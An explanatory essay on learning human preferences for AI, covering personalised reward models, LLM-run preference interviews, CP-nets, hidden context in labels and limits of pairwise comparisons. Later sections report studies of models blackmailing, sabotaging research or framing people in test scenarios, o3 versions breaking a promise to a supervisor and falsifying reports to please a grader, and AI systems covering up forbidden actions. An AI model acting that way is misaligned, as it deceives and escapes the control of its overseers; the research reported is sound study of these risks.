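LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared in the second test. Bose and colleagues kept the features of an existing reward model fixed and learned only a linear layer on top, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The choice of model or the training method might explain the difference, but a developer can't count on four comparisons to improve predictions by ten points. VRF's advantage over one shared model is about 5 points for the simulated users and 1 to 2 points for real people.

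VRF tries to make better use of scarce answers by also estimating the uncertainty in its estimate of each person's preferences. Each comparison gives an estimate of the person's position in a space of preferences, with a variance. VRF combines these estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison gives a position of 1 with a variance of 1 and another gives 3 with a variance of 4, the combined position is 1.4 and the variance is 0.8. VRF then gives more weight to the base functions positioned close to the person, and makes less confident predictions when those functions disagree.

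This improved the model's probabilities more than its accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.4 percentage points for the shared model to 2.7 for VRF. Trustworthy probabilities help a learner decide whether to ask another question, which the robot with the wrong prior did poorly.

These methods need few answers from each new person because other people have already supplied many. Bose and colleagues' simulated users provided 45,000 comparisons before the first new user arrived. PReF also works best when several people judge the same pair of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues say that most available datasets lack this overlap, so they relied on simulated judgments for much of their work.

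As with the café's dish features, more answers can't reveal a taste that the shared base functions leave out. LoRe also doesn't allow negative weights, so if the base functions score only brevity and warmth, it can't represent someone who wants long, cool responses. PReF can, because it allows negative weights.

Conditional preferences pose the same problem. A base function can favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice, which benefits everyone who shares this pattern. But someone with the opposite pattern needs a negative weight on this function or another base function. If nobody in the original data had the opposite pattern, the program had no examples from which to learn a function for it.

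### Questions in words

Susan could also tell the robot that she never reads about politics. That statement covers every article on the subject, while a comparison between two articles doesn't show why she chose one of them.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. The study asked 388 participants about which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. Others instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

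People disagreed enough to make the interviews worthwhile. Their answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about what a 77 to 23 split gives. In six of ten comparisons, GPT-4 predicted a participant's decisions better after asking its own questions than after reading a paragraph the participant wrote. This rose to seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the difference on the moral one could be due to chance. Participants found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

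For the articles, open-ended questions also did significantly better than labelling examples for the same five minutes. At five seconds each, Susan could answer 60 comparisons in that time, which would give at most 60 bits of information. A sentence takes longer to write, but it can settle many comparisons.

What people write about their preferences can be wrong, however. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with people's paragraphs than with no information about them, though Li and colleagues say this could be noise. Statements can also be ambiguous. In Li and colleagues' example, someone who says they like to read about tennis may want news of tournaments or advice on their own serve.

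### Combining words with probabilities

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use a language model to set up the problem and a separate program to choose the questions. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program gives each feature a weight with a prior centred on zero. The prior is wider for features that GPT-4 considers more important.
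3. It considers every pair of options that have two features each, and picks the pair with the largest information gain. With ten features there are 990 such pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question in ordinary language and adds example articles.
5. After each answer, the program updates the probabilities of the weights under the logistic choice model.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN improved its predictions more than versions in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons or predicted the choices from the same answers. Predictions were significantly worse when people saw the bare list of features instead of a question in words. Handa and colleagues' charts of these results combine accuracy and speed, so they don't show how many comparisons the system saved.

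They also asked people to rank the ten features. These rankings predicted choices poorly, and so did a ranking based on OPEN's weights. The weights themselves did better. Knowing that Susan cares more about science than about sport isn't enough to predict whether she'll choose a dull science article or an exciting sports report. People find rankings easier to state than weights, but comparisons can supply the weights.

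Using a language model to suggest the features also brings in the model's prior. One person who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that the chatbot missed much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Both studies used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Newer models may ask better questions and interpret the answers more accurately, but people would still sometimes misdescribe what they want.

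Shenfeld and colleagues tested learning from a few comparisons against using a written description. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how a chatbot should treat them, and responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9 percent of the time. PReF's responses beat ordinary ones 76.7 percent of the time after five comparisons and 80.2 percent after ten. But language models simulating the participants made these comparisons and judged the results, so the test shows how well each method matched a simulation of the person.

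### What a written rule can save

Susan may help her robot most by telling it which attributes don't matter. The robot asked six questions about her jacket, and five of them only established that the rest of the outfit made no difference. If she tells it all the arrows in her CP-net, it needs only one answer per row.

| CP-net with at most three parents per attribute | Comparisons to find arrows and rows | Comparisons if the person states the arrows |
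|---|---|---|
| 20 attributes | up to 1,630 | up to 143 |
| 1,000 attributes | up to 187,940 | up to 7,983 |

Susan could also fill in all four rows for the shirt with one statement: "A red shirt if my jacket and trousers match, otherwise a white one." But the robot still has to interpret "match". If Susan later buys a navy jacket, the rule doesn't specify whether she thinks navy matches black. A few comparisons would settle this better than a longer definition.

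Her statement might also leave out a parent. The robot can check it without learning her preferences from scratch. If her rules are wrong about more than 5 percent of swaps, 59 random swaps have at least a 95 percent chance of revealing an error. The robot could need 1,495 random swaps, by the earlier formula, to learn a CP-net over 20 attributes with at most one parent each to the same accuracy. Checking takes fewer because there is only one model to test. A rule that fails the check can still be a useful starting point, since the robot only has to find the exceptions.

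### Training on principles and reasons

Developers of language models also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *constitution* for its Claude models describes the character they should have and explains why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching a model such reasons improves its behaviour in new situations more than examples of good behaviour do. The tests used fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of additional training.

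| Additional training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model explains what to do. These conversations looked much less like the test, yet they achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The result also depended on Claude rewriting each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

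Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from their reinforcement learning to select good responses to the similar scenarios. This worked even worse than the selection that led to 15 percent. They believe the preference model was poor at scoring what was appropriate in these situations. Its scores weren't reliable for a new kind of decision, which is a general coverage problem with reward models.

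Models can also learn principles from documents that contain no example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they weren't just learning to recite its principles.

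Results on other tests are a stronger reason to prefer principles. Training a model on scenarios similar to the test lowered misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits of its behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of these audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to the test can hide a problem without fixing it.

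These experiments test principles against examples of good behaviour, not against human comparisons, so they don't show how many comparisons a principle replaces. The reasoned responses may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they still think good reinforcement learning is necessary.

Later experience at Anthropic suggests more caution. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers who rely on written principles therefore need to test the model in situations unlike those in its training data. The 59 swaps that check Susan's rules are similarly limited, because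 they can reveal mistakes only in the kinds of outfit the robot draws them from.

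## What can comparisons not settle, however many are collected?

Suppose an assistant can explain a vaccine in a technical way or a simple way. Half of the labellers are experts, who choose the technical answer 90 percent of the time, and half are novices, who choose the simple answer 90 percent of the time. In the pooled data, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the logistic choice model gives both the same utility, just as it would if nobody cared which one they got. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to a million reduces the standard error of the estimated difference from 0.2 to 0.002, but the estimate remains zero.

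If the developer records who is an expert, 45 labels from each group are enough to estimate differences of 2.2 in opposite directions, each with a standard error of 0.5. Expertise then becomes a parent of the preference for technical answers, like the jacket in Susan's CP-net.

Recording the condition also allows better answers. Suppose two groups each value their own favourite answer at 2.2, the other group's favourite at 0, and an in-between answer at 1.5. An assistant that can't tell which group is asking does best with the in-between answer, but if it can tell, it can give everyone an answer worth 2.2 to them.

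Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a condition *hidden context*. It is anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who is answering, their mood, or how they understood the instructions. In the Anthropic HH dataset, for example, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and developers often train on both sets together without marking which set each comparison came from.

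Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52 percent of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4 percent, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on both sets preferred the harmful response for 25 percent.

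They also prove that, in general, a reward model trained on pooled answers ranks the options by their average win rate, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs and no restriction on the scores it can give. The top option is therefore the Borda winner, which the café could find by comparing each blend with random opponents. This ranking matches the one by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people more than others.

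### When people differ in how much they care

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, matters a great deal to a minority and slightly annoys everyone else. The table adds illustrative numbers for two possible groups of users. In both groups, 20 percent of users have low incomes and everyone answers according to the logistic choice model.

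| | Gain for low-income students | Gain for the others | Average gain | Comparisons won by the grant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of users | 5 | −1 | 0.20 | 41.4% |
| Second group of users | 3 | −0.95 | −0.16 | 41.4% |

To maximize average utility, the chatbot should mention the grant to the first group and leave it out for the second. But the two groups' pooled answers are identical, so no amount of data can show which group it is serving. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this problem can arise with a single prompt and two responses unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the difference in utility. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so someone who gains 5 chooses the information only slightly more often than someone who gains 3.

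Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They define a training method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses A over B with a probability given by the logistic function of $\beta(u(A)-u(B))$. If each person answers only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

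$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If people choose a worthless option over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so users may get only 43 percent of the achievable average.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 19 percent of people give response A a utility of 1 and all other responses 0, while the other 81 percent give A 0 and all other responses 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits almost exactly 50–50. A's average utility is 0.19 and each other response's is 0.08, but there is no way to tell from people's answers that A has the higher average.

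*Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, achieves the lowest possible distortion. Ordinary reward-model training has a distortion of at most 5.5 for the same $\beta$ if it can move the language model to any response and the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If training must keep the language model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

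For example, suppose 96 percent of people give response C a utility of 1, A 0.22 and B 0, while the other 4 percent give B a utility of 1 and A and C 0. If nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C, A wins 4.6 percent of the time and B wins 4.9 percent, so B gets the higher score. This does no harm if the language model can write C. But if it almost never writes C and has to stay close to its starting point, training moves it from A towards B, even though A's average utility is about five times as high.

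### Getting more out of each person

The lower bound for all methods assumes one answer per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what a learner can do if people compare the same two options several times on the same task. If someone picks A in $W$ out of $d$ comparisons, one of their methods estimates the difference in utility, with $\beta = 1$, as

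$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

For someone who picks A 90 percent of the time, the true difference is 2.20. The estimate averages 0.80 with 1 answer, 2.01 with 10 and 2.16 with 20. Single estimates are still very noisy, but averaging over many people cancels the noise. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats.

To rank options whose average utilities differ by at least $\Delta$, this method needs on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats per person and task. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can succeed with fewer, up to a constant factor. A more obvious method, which forces each estimate into the allowed range before averaging, needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and uses only a constant number on average.

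These results require the repeats to be independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and gives it again adds no information. Repeats are also rare in practice. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model responses, averaged fewer than three votes per user across all pairs in its January 2024 dataset (240,000 votes from 90,000 users).

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm that learns only which response won can always pick the best of several language models. Suppose one model writes slightly better emails and another gives much better medical advice, and each wins half of the comparisons. The choice between them depends on the size of the differences, which a record of wins doesn't show. A developer could instead ask labellers to rate how much better one response is, but people use scales differently, so one labeller's 7 may be another's 9.

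Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy uses ordinary comparisons, but their reward model assumes that each response has a range of utilities with a mean and a spread. The model can then identify a divisive response because its win rate depends less on its opponent. For example, against an excellent response with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, a mediocre response with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 wins 8 percent of the time, while a divisive response with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5 wins 35 percent of the time.

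On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this method attributed 53 percent of the variation in utility to the responses, compared with 89 and 77 percent for the two sets separately. It therefore detected the hidden context without identifying it. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 percent of its utility range cut the failure rate on jailbreak prompts from 30 to 20 percent in one version and from 32 to 13 percent in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most 2 percentage points.

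The assumption can also fail. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a case in which half of all people rank one option first and the other half rank it last. With five options, each of the other four can be the favourite of only 12.5 percent of people. Every pair still splits 50–50, so comparing the divisive option with more opponents doesn't reveal that more people rank it first.

### Rewards that fit the same answers

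Even if everyone has the same tastes, comparing whole sequences of actions doesn't settle how the reward is divided among the actions. Suppose Susan's robot has to open the wardrobe and bring her a coat. She compares complete attempts, so her answers depend only on each attempt's total reward. A reward of 1 for opening the wardrobe and 4 for bringing the coat fits her answers as well as 3 and 2, because both add up to 5.

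Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that comparisons can't tell apart. The wardrobe example is a case of *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi$ to every situation and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation}) - \Phi(\text{current situation})$$

to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a complete attempt, these additions cancel out except for a constant that depends on the start. In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 when the wardrobe is open and 0 otherwise, without discounting.

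Suppose Susan gives unlimited answers that follow the logistic model exactly. If she compares only complete attempts, her answers determine the rewards except for potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting point and the rewards for steps that the robot can never reach. If she can also compare parts of attempts, only the rewards for impossible steps remain open. Error-free answers leave more open, including the overall scale of the rewards, just as Susan's error-free choices couldn't show whether her jacket was worth 3 or 30.

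Whether this matters depends on what the robot has to do. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so a robot that stays in the same home can use any of the rewards that match her answers. But if it learned in a home without stairs, her answers don't limit the reward for falling down them. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each settles something the other doesn't. But most of the sources they examined have similar gaps, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

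### Preferences and mistakes

If Susan always picks the black jacket, she may prefer black, she may prefer white but always choose the jacket she likes less, or she may have no preference and pick black out of habit. The logistic choice model excludes the second explanation by assuming that people usually choose the option they prefer.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without any assumption about how people turn their values into choices, every set of values fits every pattern of behaviour. More data can't help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

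Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person's values and way of choosing. A program in which Susan likes white and always picks what she likes least is almost as short as one in which she likes black and picks what she likes most, since it only reverses two signs. They also argue that a realistic account of a person, with all their biases, is longer than a useless one in which the person values doing whatever they do, so a preference for simplicity would favour the useless account.

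Comparisons alone can't establish which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. A learner that treats every regular pattern as a preference would conclude that the digits change what the wine is worth to someone. Most people would call this a bias, but the learner would have to get that judgment from a source other than the comparisons.

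Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone has acted against their own interests, so they must share some assumptions about values and mistakes. A learner that starts with a few of these assumptions might be able to infer the rest.

### Do people prefer things "other things equal"?

CP-nets make a different assumption, about the form of preferences. They read a statement such as "fish over meat" as holding other things equal.

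da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, compared this reading with three others. They asked 30 psychology students to rank eight menus, which combined fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. The students also compared 31 pairs, made up of all 28 pairs of menus and three pairs of single items, such as fish and meat. The researchers derived general statements from each student's answers and used each reading to turn them back into a ranking.

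| Reading of "fish over meat" | Rankings it requires | Contradictions | Distance from the student's favourite menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other things equal | Fish beats meat with the same wine and dessert | 36.6% | 1.5 |
| Strong | Every fish menu beats every meat menu | 10% | 0.83 |
| Pessimistic | Some meat menu is worse than every fish menu | 0% | 0.62 |
| Optimistic | Some fish menu is better than every meat menu | 0% | 0.55 |

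The third column shows how often the statements contradicted one another under each reading. The last shows the average number of levels between the student's favourite menu and the top of the reconstructed ranking. "Other things equal" did worst on both measures. Over the whole ranking it did no worse than the others, with an average distance of 2.44 levels compared with 2.46 to 2.54, although this covers only 19 students.

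The evidence against "other things equal" is weaker than it looks. The optimistic and pessimistic readings impose few constraints, so statements rarely contradict each other under them. The strong reading requires every fish menu to beat every meat menu, including those with the same wine and dessert. Statements that are consistent under the strong reading must therefore be consistent under "other things equal" too, yet the reported contradiction rate is higher for "other things equal". The procedure that built the rankings may explain this. The researchers left a direct comparison with CP-nets for later work, and they don't claim that everyone follows the same reading in every situation.

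They also give an example of a problem that could affect any CP-net learner. Someone may prefer fish to meat but prefer poultry to red tuna. If the menu lists only "fish" or "meat", the kind of fish is hidden context, and the person's answers will look inconsistent.

### Preferences that the question helps to form

All these methods assume that people have a preference before anyone asks. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A learner that didn't record position would infer a utility difference of about 1.4 between identical stockings.

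Developers can cancel that effect by randomising the order. Answers that people make up on the spot are harder to correct for. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. One participant, comparing two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

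This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so participants had nothing to compare it with, and some of their explanations still described the response they had actually chosen. Earlier experiments that Wu cites are stronger evidence that a swap can change a preference. When experimenters swapped people's choices between faces, the false choices influenced later ones, and when they reversed people's answers about politics, people's voting intentions shifted.

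In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences at all before combining them. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing these annotators can also skew the results, because people may be less consistent on questions they find difficult, and consistent annotators can share a bias.

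Standard accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. Wu reversed 10 percent of the labels in a training set, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Learning to please the grader

More comparisons can improve a reward model or other grader, but that wouldn't show whether a language model trained on the grader's scores had learned to do what people want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If comparisons did settle what people want, and the grader scored every response accordingly, the language model would behave the same in both cases.

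Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed these roles. They used training to introduce the claims because a model might disbelieve claims placed in the prompt or recognise a test.

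In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. It broke its promise 87 percent of the time even though its documents stated that the company's leadership wanted honesty. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

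The effect also appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions chose the grader's preference more often, but their responses to conflicts between other parties changed little. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

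These results come from one training run without safety training, and mostly from coding tasks, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. But the late version sometimes did so even without invented documents. For example, when asked for a random odd number, it answered 4 after coming across stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers.
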